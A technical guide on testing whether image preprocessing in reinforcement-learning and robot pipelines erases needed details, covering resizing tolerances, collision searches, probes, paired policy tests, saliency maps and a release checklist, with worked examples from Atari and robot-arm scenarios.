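Suppose the training pipeline shrank Atari frames with Pillow's bilinear method and the port uses OpenCV's. The reference frame is black except for a laser in row 102, one pixel high, eight wide and with a grey value of 200. Pillow spreads the laser over two output rows with a value of 40 each. OpenCV computes its nearest output rows from rows 100 and 101 and from rows 103 and 104, so the laser disappears. (One row higher, it would arrive at 150 instead of 72.)

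Now compare this with a harmless port that rounds differently and changes half of the pixels by one level:

| Port | Mean difference per pixel | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rounding | 0.5 levels | 1 level |
| Laser missing | 0.05 levels | 40 levels |

The missing laser changes the output by about 336 levels in total, which averages to about 0.05 per pixel over 7,056 pixels. A test that allows a mean difference of 0.1 would accept the port that erases the laser and reject the harmless one. The check should therefore limit the largest difference at any pixel.

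To choose the limit, the builder needs two measurements. One is the largest difference between machines that are known to work correctly, say 1 level. The other is the smallest contrast, C, that a needed distinction keeps after preprocessing. If the port may change every pixel by up to t levels, two situations can each move t levels towards the other, which leaves

remaining contrast = C − 2t

For the robot arm at 224 by 224 pixels, the smallest contrast is 15 levels, between the glove and the bench. A tolerance of 2 levels allows for rounding and leaves a contrast of at least 11 levels, well above the camera noise of 2 or 3 levels. If correct machines already differed by 8 levels, no tolerance would work, and the builder would have to change the library or train on the port's output. The tolerance also has to be in the units of the stored output, so after scaling to 0–1, 2 levels become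 about 0.008.

The reference frames must include content that each kind of mismatch would change. Swapping red and blue doesn't change a grey scene, and mirroring doesn't change a symmetrical one, so the check would miss those errors. A useful set includes coloured patches, text or another asymmetrical shape, the smallest important objects in several positions, and numeric readings near and beyond the clipping limits. If the policy stacks frames, the reference must be a short sequence so that the check also covers their order and spacing.

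### Comparing logged inputs with training inputs

Reference frames enter the pipeline after the camera, so they can't reveal changes in the camera itself, such as stronger compression or a new default exposure. To catch those changes, the builder should record a sample of the arrays that the network receives in deployment and compare them with the training inputs. Useful figures include the range, mean and spread of each channel and the share of readings at a clipping limit. If red averages 110 and blue 85 in training, but red averages 85 and blue 110 in deployment, someone has probably swapped the channels. If every pressure input equals the clipping limit of 4, the normalization statistics are missing.

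A difference in these figures may also come from a new site with darker walls. The program should save the raw observation with each sampled input so that the builder can later run the training module on it to find the cause. If the result differs from the logged input by more than the tolerance, the error is in the deployment code. If the two agree, the cause is in the camera or the surroundings, and the policy may need new training data even though its preprocessing is correct.

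## Testing the pipeline before training

Reference frames can show that two copies of a pipeline match, but both copies may erase the same detail, such as a red lamp. Training often hides this kind of fault. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* warns that most of the time a misconfigured network "will train but silently work a bit worse". Four checks can find lost distinctions before training. Looking at the inputs takes minutes, playing or labelling from them takes hours, and programming a collision search or a set of probes may take days.

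### Looking at the exact arrays

The builder should inspect the array that enters the network rather than the camera image or an intermediate image from the pipeline. One line of code just before the network call can save the array together with the raw observation it came from.

The display must not alter the inputs it shows. Enlarging an 84 by 84 input by a factor of eight with nearest-neighbour resampling gives a 672 by 672 picture in which each input pixel is a solid 8 by 8 square. Black should always stand for 0 and white for the highest possible value, so that scaling errors stay visible. The frames of a stack should appear side by side, with the oldest first. Playing successive inputs as a video shows whether objects blink, jump or move backwards.

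If an event appears in one frame in 1,000, a random sample of 500 frames has only a 39% chance of including it. The builder should therefore pick frames by event, using the list of distinctions the policy needs, and check each detail where it is smallest and faintest.

For each trained Atari model, Such and colleagues released 2,500 steps of play stored as raw frames, processed four-frame inputs and console memory, so a builder can compare the three without running a game. Robot tools usually show the camera images but not the policy's processed inputs. Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet* for LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, lists a command that saves a test image from every camera. Arm's *Prepare the recording workspace* explains how to replay a recorded episode with the camera images and the robot's actions on one screen. Any resizing or normalisation in the policy's own code happens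 later, so the builder has to save the resulting arrays separately.

Looking at the preprocessed frames catches large faults, such as the missing fish in Seaquest, a crop that removes a gauge, or frames stacked in the wrong order. It misses faint differences and anything the viewer doesn't think to look for. A viewer who has seen the raw frame also knows what should be there, and can easily recognise a lamp in a blur that would mean nothing on its own.

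### Letting a person play or label

In a stricter check, a person attempts the task using only the processed inputs. Hafner did this for his Doom agents. His pipeline shrank the game's smallest screen from 160 by 120 pixels to 80 by 60. He reports that "based on human testing", both the grey frames and the frame differences kept enough information for successful play.

Hafner doesn't say who played, for how long or with what score, so the test is weak evidence that any particular detail is still readable. For example, someone could play well for a while without being able to read the player's health or ammunition on the screen. A person's success shows that the information is there, but not that a network will learn to use it. The trained agents still scored poorly, which Hafner attributes to limited training.

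A person also remembers earlier frames, so the test can make a short frame stack look sufficient when it isn't. In Hafner's experiments, agents turned away from an enemy, forgot it and often died when it attacked from behind, whereas a human player would remember the enemy. To test only the stack, the builder can show the person isolated stacks in random order and ask what they would do next.

OpenAI added the play function to Gym after the Seaquest incident so that people could check whether a game was still playable after preprocessing, and the current version's documentation still recommends it for this. But Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.utils.play* shows that the window displays the output of the environment's render function, not the observation. Wrappers that shrink or grey the observation normally don't change the rendered picture, so the person would play in full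 colour while the agent received small grey frames, and the check would pass every time. The function also passes each processed observation to an optional callback, which can draw it in a second window, but the builder then has to cover the first window.

For robots, Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* gives the rule of thumb that a person should be able to do the task by looking only at the camera images. The same rule works for processed inputs, provided the person can't see the robot directly.

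Labelling is often better than playing because it tests one fact at a time, including facts that seldom arise in play. For example, a person looks at processed inputs from a set where half show a red lamp and half a green one, and labels the colour in each. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so a score like that shows that some colour information survives the processing, though a robot that must stop at red has to make far fewer mistakes.

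Networks can detect some things that people miss, and vice versa. Suppose a patch of 8 by 8 pixels is two grey levels brighter when a machine is running. Hardly anyone would notice two levels out of 255, but a network can add up the 64 pixels to get a difference of 128. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only 2 × √64 = 16, so the network could in principle tell the two cases apart almost perfectly. A person failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the fact is missing. A person can also use a lifetime of experience to read a smudged digit that a small network would need many examples to recognise.

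### Searching for collisions

A simulator allows a direct test, because it can produce two situations that differ in a single fact. The search goes through the list of needed distinctions:

1. Choose a fact, such as whether the lamp is red, and draw a random simulator state.
2. Copy the state and change only that fact.
3. Produce both observations. If the policy receives a stack, run both copies for the length of the stack with the same actions and the same random numbers.
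4. If the raw observations are identical, record a sensor problem and go to the next pair.
5. Process both observations. Record M, the largest difference at any pixel, S, the sum of the absolute differences, and n, the number of values that differ.
6. Flag the pair if M < 4σ and S < 4σ√n, where σ is the noise in one processed pixel. Also flag it if n is 0.
7. Repeat for many states, and report the flagged share by fact, size, colour and position.

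The simulator should run without added noise in these steps, so that every difference comes from the changed fact. Repeated recordings of an unchanging scene give the noise level σ.

A small bright object gives a large M, while a large faint one can have a small M and a large S. With the factor of 4, even a detector given the object's exact location would be wrong about 2% of the time at the threshold. A factor of 6 would reduce this to about 0.1%, which suits facts that would cause serious problems if missed. The formula for S assumes that noise at different pixels is independent. When flickering light changes many pixels together, the builder should measure how much their sum varies between the repeated recordings.

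Here is an invented example. A camera delivers images 420 pixels square, and the pipeline converts them to grey and averages each 5 by 5 block into one pixel, which gives 84 by 84. The fact is whether a square object lies on a bench with a grey value of 80. With σ = 2, a pair passes if M is at least 8 or S is at least 8√n. The set covers four colours, five sizes and all 25 ways in which an object can line up with the blocks, each at two places on the bench, for a total of 1,000 pairs. The table shows how many of the 50 pairs in each group the search flags:

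| Side of object in camera pixels | White, 175 levels from bench | Blue, 62 levels | Green, 33 levels | Red, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 18 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All sizes | 50 | 68 | 108 | 200 |

The search flags 426 pairs. In 68 of them, all red, the processed inputs are identical, and in the other 358 they differ by less than the threshold. The overall rate of 43% means little because it depends on how many small or red objects the builder put in the set. Pure red has a grey value of 76, almost the same as the bench, so red objects vanish at every size up to 5 pixels. Keeping colour would unflag 150 of the 200 red pairs, leaving only those with single-pixel objects.

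Whether a blue object 2 pixels wide passes depends on its position. If it lies inside a single block, it changes one output pixel by 10 levels and passes. If it straddles a boundary, it changes two output pixels by 5 levels each, or four by 2 each, and fails. A test that always puts the object in the same place could miss this.

Using the sum S avoids flagging some pairs that the largest difference M would flag. In the worst alignment, a white object 2 pixels wide changes four output pixels by 7 levels each, so M is just under 8, but S is 28, well above the required 16. Red objects 20 pixels wide never change any pixel by more than 4 levels, but the changes add up to about 64, and the threshold is at most 40. Someone looking at the picture might well miss such an object.

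Atari games have no camera noise, so strictly speaking, two inputs collide only if they are identical. Differences of one or two levels are still worth flagging, because a network may need a lot of training to use them.

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) makes it easier to build the pairs. It adds functions to Atari environments that read and overwrite the console's memory, and it can keep the last four frames in the standard 84 by 84 greyscale format. A builder can change a byte and process the resulting frames, but one fact doesn't always correspond to one byte. In Kangaroo, for example, several memory values together give the player's position, and changing only one may produce a situation that never occurs in the game.

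*JAXtari* (2026) avoids this by reimplementing the games with explicit state variables, such as positions and velocities, that a program can change between two steps. The state includes the game's random number generator, so a copied state draws the same random numbers as the original. The software can run thousands of copies at once on one GPU, so a program can search many positions quickly. Because people rewrote the games by hand, the builder should repeat any important finding in the original emulator if the policy will play there.

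The search covers only facts on the list. To find others, the builder can store each processed input from a long run with the simulator state that produced it, then look for identical inputs with different states. Most matches will be harmless, so someone has to check whether the best action differs between the states. The first search also ignores correlated cues because it holds everything else fixed. It will flag the lamp even if a barrier always drops when the lamp turns red. The builder can then decide whether to rely on the barrier.

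### Comparing probes on raw and processed inputs

Collision pairs show whether a difference survives in otherwise identical scenes. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact, tests whether a network can find that difference while everything else varies. The builder trains one probe on raw observations and another on processed inputs, using the same scenes and labels. The results can combine in four ways:

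| Raw | Processed | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The fact survives, or a correlated cue does | Test the probe on collision pairs |
| Works | Fails | Preprocessing removed the fact or made it harder to learn | Check M and S for this fact |
| Fails | Works | Preprocessing made the fact easier to learn | Keep the step |
| Fails | Fails | The sensor missed the fact, the labels are wrong, or the probe is too weak | Check the labels, then try a stronger probe |

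The third combination can occur because discarding irrelevant detail can help a probe that has limited data. The raw observation must still contain the fact, because φ computed the processed input from it.

For a fair comparison, the probes on the raw and processed frames need the same design. A linear probe on a raw Atari frame has about 14 times as many weights to fit as one on an 84 by 84 grey frame. One remedy is to enlarge the processed frame back to 210 by 160 and copy its grey values into three channels, which makes the inputs the same size without restoring any lost detail.

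A failed probe doesn't prove that a fact is absent. The clearest evidence comes from Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, who trained probes to predict facts from the console's memory in 22 games. Their scores are F1 values, where 1 is perfect. All the methods in the table received the same grey frames at full size:

| Method | Position of small objects | Score, clock, lives and other displays |
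|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe on an untrained image encoder | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe and encoder trained together | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Training the encoder along with the linear probe raised the score for balls and missiles from 0.19 to 0.66 on the same frames, so the low score with an untrained encoder didn't mean that these objects were almost invisible. The remaining gap doesn't prove that information was lost, because the probe had to choose the exact value of a memory byte from 256 possibilities, and an answer one pixel off counted as wrong.

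These results are for full-size frames, so they don't show what the final resize to 84 by 84 removes. Repeating the probes on the resized frames could measure that.

A probe can fail because it is weak or because preprocessing removed the information it needs. To tell which, the builder can make the fact easier to detect in the raw observation, for example by making a lamp three times as large. If the probe still fails, the problem is the probe or its training. If it detects the large lamp but not the normal one, it is more likely that preprocessing removed the information, and the collision search can settle whether it did.

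A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. If 95% of lamps are green, a probe that always outputs "green" is right 95% of the time, so the test set should contain equal numbers of red and green lamps. Neighbouring frames in a recording are almost identical, so each episode should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Anand and colleagues made sure that no test frame duplicated a training frame. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 10,000.

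They dropped facts that varied too little, using a cutoff of 0.6 on entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If they measured it in bits, a yes-or-no fact that is true in fewer than about 15% of frames would be dropped. Dropping such facts makes sense for comparing encoders but is wrong for a safety check, where a builder should collect extra examples of rare facts instead.

### Where the labels come from

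The collision search creates its own labels, because the program controls which fact changes. Probes need a label for every frame. For Atari games, Gymnasium can return the console's 128 bytes of memory, but someone has to work out what each byte means. Anand and colleagues did this with annotated copies of the games' program code, which gave them 308 labelled variables. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) notes that some cartridges carried extra memory, in one case another 128 bytes, so some facts may be missing from the console's own memory.

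Delfosse and colleagues provide labels as a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and colour. Their toolkit can extract the list from memory or from the colours on the screen. The memory method is about 50 times as fast and keeps track of objects that blink or hide behind others. Labels for these hidden objects can create false failures when testing a probe. If the label includes a ghost that the raw frame doesn't show, no probe can find it in that frame, and preprocessing didn't cause the failure. The screen method lists only visible objects, so its labels are fairer for testing φ on single frames. Where the two methods disagree, the sensor's raw frame is missing a fact at that moment.

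Other simulators often supply labels directly. MiniHack, a collection of small grid-based games, can return the pixels and a symbolic map of the same scene in one observation.

### How many cases are enough

A check that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the true rate is then no higher than this:

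| Independent cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If one case fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two failures it is about 6.3/n.

This number of cases is needed for each fact separately, and for each size or colour that might behave differently. Results from a thousand easy cases are not evidence about the 50 hard ones. The cases must also resemble those the robot will meet and be independent of each other, so 300 frames of one lamp during one approach count as little more than one case.

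The worse a miss is, the lower the limit on the miss rate has to be. In the robot arm's list, missing a red lamp has a loss of 10 and missing a hand near the gripper has a loss of 1,000. After 300 cases without a miss, the miss rate for red lamps could still be 0.01, which gives an average loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 per lamp. Reaching the same limit on average loss for hands takes 30,000 cases without a miss, which is practical in a simulator but not with a real arm.

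When there are few possibilities, testing them all is better than sampling. The 1,000 pairs on the bench include every alignment of an object with the pixel blocks, so a zero in that table covers every alignment for that size and colour on this bench, but not on a different one.

### When only recordings exist

Many builders have recordings from a real machine but no simulator. The most useful frames are those just before and after a fact changes. If the camera is fixed and the lamp switches from green to red between two frames, the pair is nearly as good as one from a simulator. Builders can measure the noise level from pairs of neighbouring frames in which nothing changes.

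If the recordings contain too few such moments, the builder can stage them by parking the robot and switching the lamp by hand in different lighting. Editing raw images takes less work but is riskier, since a pasted lamp may have sharper edges than a real one and stay visible after preprocessing when a real one would not. Pasting a red lamp into one copy and a green lamp into the other at least gives both the same edges.

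Recordings of human operators can also reveal distinctions that nobody listed. The builder finds pairs of frames whose processed inputs are almost identical but where the operator acted differently, then looks at the raw frames to see why. Many pairs will reflect ordinary variation between operators. Others will show a warning light, a gesture or a misplaced part that preprocessing removed.

Small datasets limit what these checks can prove. For a simple grasping task, Hugging Face suggests recording at least 50 episodes to start, ten for each object position. If one independent frame is checked from each episode and the object's edge is still visible in all 50, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% overall and 26% at any single position.

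All of this requires the raw observations. If the recording software saves only the 84 by 84 grey frames, nobody can later tell which lamps were red, so the builder should keep at least a sample of raw data from the first day of recording.

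## Testing the trained policy before deployment

The trained policy needs its own tests because a network may not use all the information in its input. Even if checks before training show that a red lamp is still visible in the processed input, the policy may not stop for it. The most useful test is the paired test, which presents two situations that differ in only one fact and records whether the policy's action changes as it should.

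### How to run a paired test

The collision search already produces suitable pairs of situations. For each pair, the builder runs the whole pipeline on both situations, gives both results to the policy and records both actions. If the policy's actions also depend on earlier inputs, the history must be the same in both runs. If the policy samples its actions, the builder should compare the action probabilities. For an action such as a speed, the builder needs to set a threshold below which it counts as a stop.

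When shown a signal lamp, the policy can go on green and stop on red, go on both, stop on both, or stop on green and go on red. A robot that never moves would pass a test that used only red lamps.

The change should affect the situation, not only the picture. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) recommend editing a game's state and letting the game draw the new frame, because edited pixels can form a picture the game would never produce. They also warn about "fat-hand" changes, which alter more than intended. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

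A game can undo a tester's edits. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Toybox* that the enemies in Amidar probably follow a fixed list of positions. If so, an enemy that a tester moves would jump back at the next step. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain in *HackAtari* that Pong stores the opponent's position in two bytes of memory and keeps overwriting one of them. A builder should check that an edit is still there a few frames later.

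The set should also include pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the machine's casing. The policy should choose the same action for both, and a different action suggests that it relies on a misleading cue.

### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose a builder tests a robot on 200 pairs. In 160 pairs, the lamp is 8 pixels wide in the camera image, and in the other 40 it is across the room and 4 pixels wide. The robot never does the exact opposite of what it should.

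| Lamp width | Pairs | Both right | Goes both times | Stops both times | Runs red | 95% interval for running red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 160 | 155 | 2 | 3 | 1.3% | 0.3% to 4.4% |
| 4 pixels | 40 | 15 | 22 | 3 | 55% | 40% to 69% |
| All | 200 | 170 | 24 | 6 | 12% | 8% to 17% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works even when there are few errors:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

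Here p is the measured error rate, n is the number of independent pairs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. As in the collision search, the rows for each size matter more than the overall rate.

Suppose that 99% of the lamps in daily work are green and 5% are small, with the usual rewards of 1 for going on green, −10 for going on red and 0 for stopping. The robot averages about 0.965 per lamp, while a perfect robot would average 0.99. The robot runs more than half of the small red lamps, but this accounts for only 0.003 of the roughly 0.025 difference.

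An ordinary trial would probably miss this. Only one lamp in 2,000 is both small and red, so a trial with 1,000 lamps has a 61% chance of containing none. Random variation also shifts the average over 1,000 lamps by about 0.009, three times the effect of the failure.

### Finding where the fact is lost

The builder next takes the failed pairs and follows the fact from the camera to the action, stopping at the first place where it is missing:

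| Place | Check | Repair if the fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | Do the two camera images differ by more than the noise? | Move or replace the camera, or add a sensor |
| Processed input | Does the pair pass the collision search? | Change the preprocessing and retrain |
| Activations | Can a probe on the network's layers predict the fact in new scenes? | Add examples in which the fact varies, unfreeze the encoder or change the network |
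| Action | Does the action change with the fact? | Add cases in which this fact alone decides the action, or correct the reward |

If the network's output does change but the robot's movement doesn't, the fault is in the code that turns outputs into commands.

Shrinking the colour image from 640 by 480 pixels to 160 by 120 would preserve the colour of a small lamp 4 pixels wide. The lamp would be one output pixel wide, and in the worst position the strongest output pixel would contain a quarter of it. With the lamp colours used earlier, red and green would still differ in that pixel by about 64 levels in the red channel, while camera noise is two or three levels. If a probe on the activations can read the colour of large lamps but not of small ones, resizing is therefore not the cause, and the robot needs more recordings of distant lamps.

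A probe should read a whole layer, because a network can spread a fact over many neurons. Such and colleagues found their submarine neuron in a network trained by reinforcement learning with gradients, but found none in networks trained by evolutionary methods. To check whether later layers use the fact, the builder can shift the activations in the probe's direction for red and record whether the robot stops.

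### Testing what robot policies know

Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, followed much of this sequence with seven robot policies built on vision-language models. In each simulated episode, two pictures lay on a table, and the robot had to put a cube on the one that matched an instruction, such as "the more smiling person". The test had 1,720 questions in 12 categories, and the robot faced each one twice, with the pictures swapped. The table gives some of the success rates:

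| Policy | Colour | Shape | Emotion | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 89% | 64% | 48% | 48% |
| π0 | 86% | 49% | 51% | 50% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 90% | 66% | 53% | 48% |
| Magma | 89% | 81% | 72% | 51% |

Each of these categories had 300 episodes, so scores between about 44% and 56% could come from guessing. The range widens to 42–58% if we count each swapped pair as one case, which is safer because the two episodes share a question.

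Swapping the pictures showed that InternVLA-M1 chose the correct public-information sign 83% of the time when the sign was on one side and 26% when it was on the other. A test that always used the first arrangement would have missed this dependence on position and made the model look competent.

Kachaev and colleagues tested whether small images explained why most robot policies were guessing by asking ordinary vision-language models where the right picture was. At 224 by 224 pixels, four models scored between 86% and 95% on emotion. At 560 by 480, one of them rose from 95% to 97% and another fell from 89% to 72%. The larger size did not generally improve scores across all the categories. A 224 by 224 image therefore contains enough information for most of the emotion questions, and resolution alone can't explain the guessing. The comparison varied image size only for models that answered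 in text, so it doesn't rule out faults elsewhere in a robot policy's pipeline.

Enlarging the pictures on the table by 40% cut OpenVLA's success on colour from 89% to 71% and π0's from 86% to 67%, even though each picture then covered more pixels. An unfamiliar layout is a more likely cause of the drop than missing detail.

Kachaev and colleagues then trained probes on every layer to predict which picture was correct, using four of the categories. In π0, the best probe on the vision-language part was right 65% of the time and the best on the part that produces actions 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. For Magma, the figures were 75% and 73%. π0 seems to lose much of the information about which picture is correct before it can affect the movement. But these accuracies are modest, and taking the best of many layers tends to overstate them.

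The three policies trained on both robot data and questions about images did better on average. This suggests that adding such questions to training could help, but the policies also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the extra training caused the better results.

### Modified games

Atari experiments usually change a game and compare whole scores, which tests many decisions at once. *HackAtari* edits the console's memory to produce 50 variations of 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on the original games from the standard stack of four grey frames and tested them on the variations. They also trained new agents on the variations, and had at least three people play both versions:

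| Variation | Agent, original game | Same agent, variation | New agent trained on variation | People, original game | People, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Pong, opponent pauses | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, player has one working arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
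| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The new agents' results are the most useful for diagnosing why the original agents failed. The new agents received frames processed in the same way and did well in the first four rows, so the frames contained the information those variations required. The original agents failed there because of what they had learned. In Kangaroo the new agents also scored 0, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the frames lacked information or the agents failed to learn. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the Kangaroo result to learning, because the agents never came across the reward for reaching the end of the level.

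Human scores rose in most of the variations, many of which make the game easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to several algorithms and network designs. It reports large performance drops on simplified games for all of them, and concludes that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

*Toybox* allows finer tests because it reimplements three Atari games so that a program can pause them, edit any part of the state and resume. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, 5° apart. The agent handled most of them, including some it may never have encountered during training, but sometimes kept the ball bouncing straight up and down without making progress.

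Their other tests show how easily a tester can misread a result. In Amidar, they placed the enemies close to the player, and the agent survived surprisingly well by using the jump button to get past them. With jumping disabled, it died quickly unless the enemies kept to their usual paths, so it had probably memorised those paths instead of learning to avoid enemies. In Space Invaders, removing two of the three shields didn't change where the agent spent its time, which is a failure only if a good player would have moved.

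A policy's preferences can also vary between training runs. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reproduced an earlier experiment on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal once its surroundings change. The agent in that experiment followed a goal object's colour instead of its shape, but changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, could reverse the preference. They traced this to which of the red, green and blue channels the agent happened to use to detect the object. The result of a paired test therefore applies only to the network tested, and the builder has to repeat the test after every retraining, even if the pipeline and data stay the same.

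### Retraining with one step removed

The most direct way to measure the effect of a preprocessing step is to train two policies that differ only in whether they use it, then compare them on each distinction. Procgen-HD did this for image size.

Retraining also takes the most compute of these tests. In the masking experiments of Blüml and colleagues, one training run on one game took 2 to 4 hours on a data-centre GPU for most of the inputs. Because results vary with the seed, each input needs several runs. Three runs with a preprocessing step and three without it would take 12 to 24 hours of GPU time for a single game, and a large robot policy needs far more. The paired tests and the diagnosis should come first, so that the builder retrains only to check a likely cause.

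Removing a preprocessing step often makes the input larger. As with Impala, that can change the network too, so a different score may not be due to the extra detail. In DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN, doubling the image's side length from 84 to 168 pixels increases the number of weights in the first fully connected layer from 1.6 million to 9.5 million.

Blüml and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect can be. Their "class masks" draw each object as a box in a colour that stands for its type, while their "planes" give each type a separate image. Both contain the same information except where boxes overlap, but agents averaged 4,549 points in Ms. Pac-Man with class masks and 7,188 with planes. Agents using planes also took longer to train, at 6 to 10 hours a run. Most of the score difference probably comes from the format and the larger input, since the planes add almost no information.

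As in *PaliGemma*, the builder can control for this by training a third policy, whose input has lost the information but keeps the larger size:

| Step under test | Input for the third policy |
|---|---|
| Greyscale | The grey image copied into three channels |
| Resizing | The small image enlarged to full size |
| Frame skip | Each kept frame repeated in place of the skipped ones |
| Clipping | No third policy needed, because the size stays the same |

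Suppose the robot gets 15 of the 40 small-lamp pairs right with images of 160 by 120 pixels and 34 with images of 320 by 240. The extra detail in the larger images may not explain the improvement. If a third policy, trained on the small images enlarged to 320 by 240, gets 31 right, the extra detail accounts for only 3 of the 19 additional pairs, and a difference of 3 in 40 could easily be chance.

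Some agents can be tested on a different kind of input without retraining. *RoboTeam* gave its agents exact object positions in place of images, which was possible because the agents could read the positions as text.

### What saliency maps can add

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small spot in the latest frame and calculating

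saliency = ½ ‖π(x) − π(x′)‖²

Here x is the processed input, x′ is the same input with the blurred spot, and π denotes the network's action scores before they are converted to probabilities. This calculation is repeated at every fifth pixel, and the frame is coloured according to the results.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" tested saliency maps on agents with a known flaw. Some agents learned from frames with added dots that revealed an expert's next move, while control agents saw random dots. Both groups scored at least as well as people and their play looked the same, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. When 31 students were asked to pick the agent with the more robust strategy, 35% chose the control agent after watching ordinary videos and 58% chose it after watching videos with saliency maps.

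The maps also suggested why an agent played Ms. Pac-Man badly. It appeared to ignore the ghosts, which led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards and notice that the agent received no penalty for being caught.

Atrey and colleagues object that researchers treat suggestions from saliency maps as explanations. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps and found that only 3 had any further experimental support. Then they tested some claims themselves. In Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the bricks, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at such gaps. When they mirrored the bricks, moving the gap to the other side, the map no longer highlighted it in the same way.

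In Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, and the agent's play got worse by different amounts while the maps stayed much the same. The agent depended on a number that a human player could ignore, but the maps alone couldn't show how it used that number. *HackAtari* reports that maps for Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible, but they don't show that the agent habitually follows the opponent.

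The Breakout result doesn't prove that the map was wrong. The agent may have responded to a gap in one place without having any general idea of a tunnel, in which case the map was accurate and people misinterpreted it. Tosch and colleagues' tests support this explanation, since their agent showed no general tendency to finish nearly complete tunnels. Atrey and colleagues still recommend the maps as an exploratory tool, and Greydanus and colleagues wrote that satisfying explanations would require many techniques. The dot test is good evidence that a map can reveal a strong misleading cue, but it is an easy case because the dots contain the whole answer.

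A map of the processed input also can't highlight a lamp that φ has already removed. If a map highlights something odd, such as a score display or a console light, the builder should check its effect with a paired test.

### A release checklist

1. Record exactly what the tests cover, including the network's weights, the preprocessing version, the camera settings and, for a hosted model, the detail setting. Any change means running the paired tests again.

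2. Set a pass mark for each distinction before seeing the results. One way is to apply the earlier limit of 0.1 on the average loss to every fact on the robot arm's list. The highest acceptable miss rate is then 0.1 ÷ loss per miss:

| Fact | Loss per miss | Highest acceptable miss rate | Pairs needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part is upside down | 2 | 5% | 60 |
| Lamp is red | 10 | 1% | 300 |
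| Pressure is above 130 | 50 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Hand near the gripper | 1,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

3. Compare the pass mark with the upper end of the interval. In the example of 200 pairs, the robot ran only 1.3% of the large red lamps, but the interval reaches 4.4%, so it fails a limit of 1% even without the small ones.

4. Report the result for every distinction, with the number of pairs, and put the worst group next to the average. For the robot, that means "runs 55% of small red lamps" beside "averages 0.965 out of 0.99".

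5. Include the pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, and a few modified scenes, such as a machine with its lamps in a different order.

6. If a distinction fails, repair the policy, keep it away from the situations in which it fails, or hand that decision to something else. A cable from the machine's controller could stop the robot on red whatever the policy does.

7. After release, track how often each tested group occurs. A new site where 40% of the lamps are small makes the old average meaningless, even if the policy hasn't changed.

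8. Save the raw observation, the processed input and the action for the seconds before every operator intervention. These recordings supply new pairs, including for facts that nobody put on the list.

9. Decide in advance what will take the policy out of service. Suppose the robot meets 50 red lamps a month and the controller's log shows each one it runs. If the true rate were 1%, three or more in a month would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The builder should investigate every one and withdraw the policy at the third.
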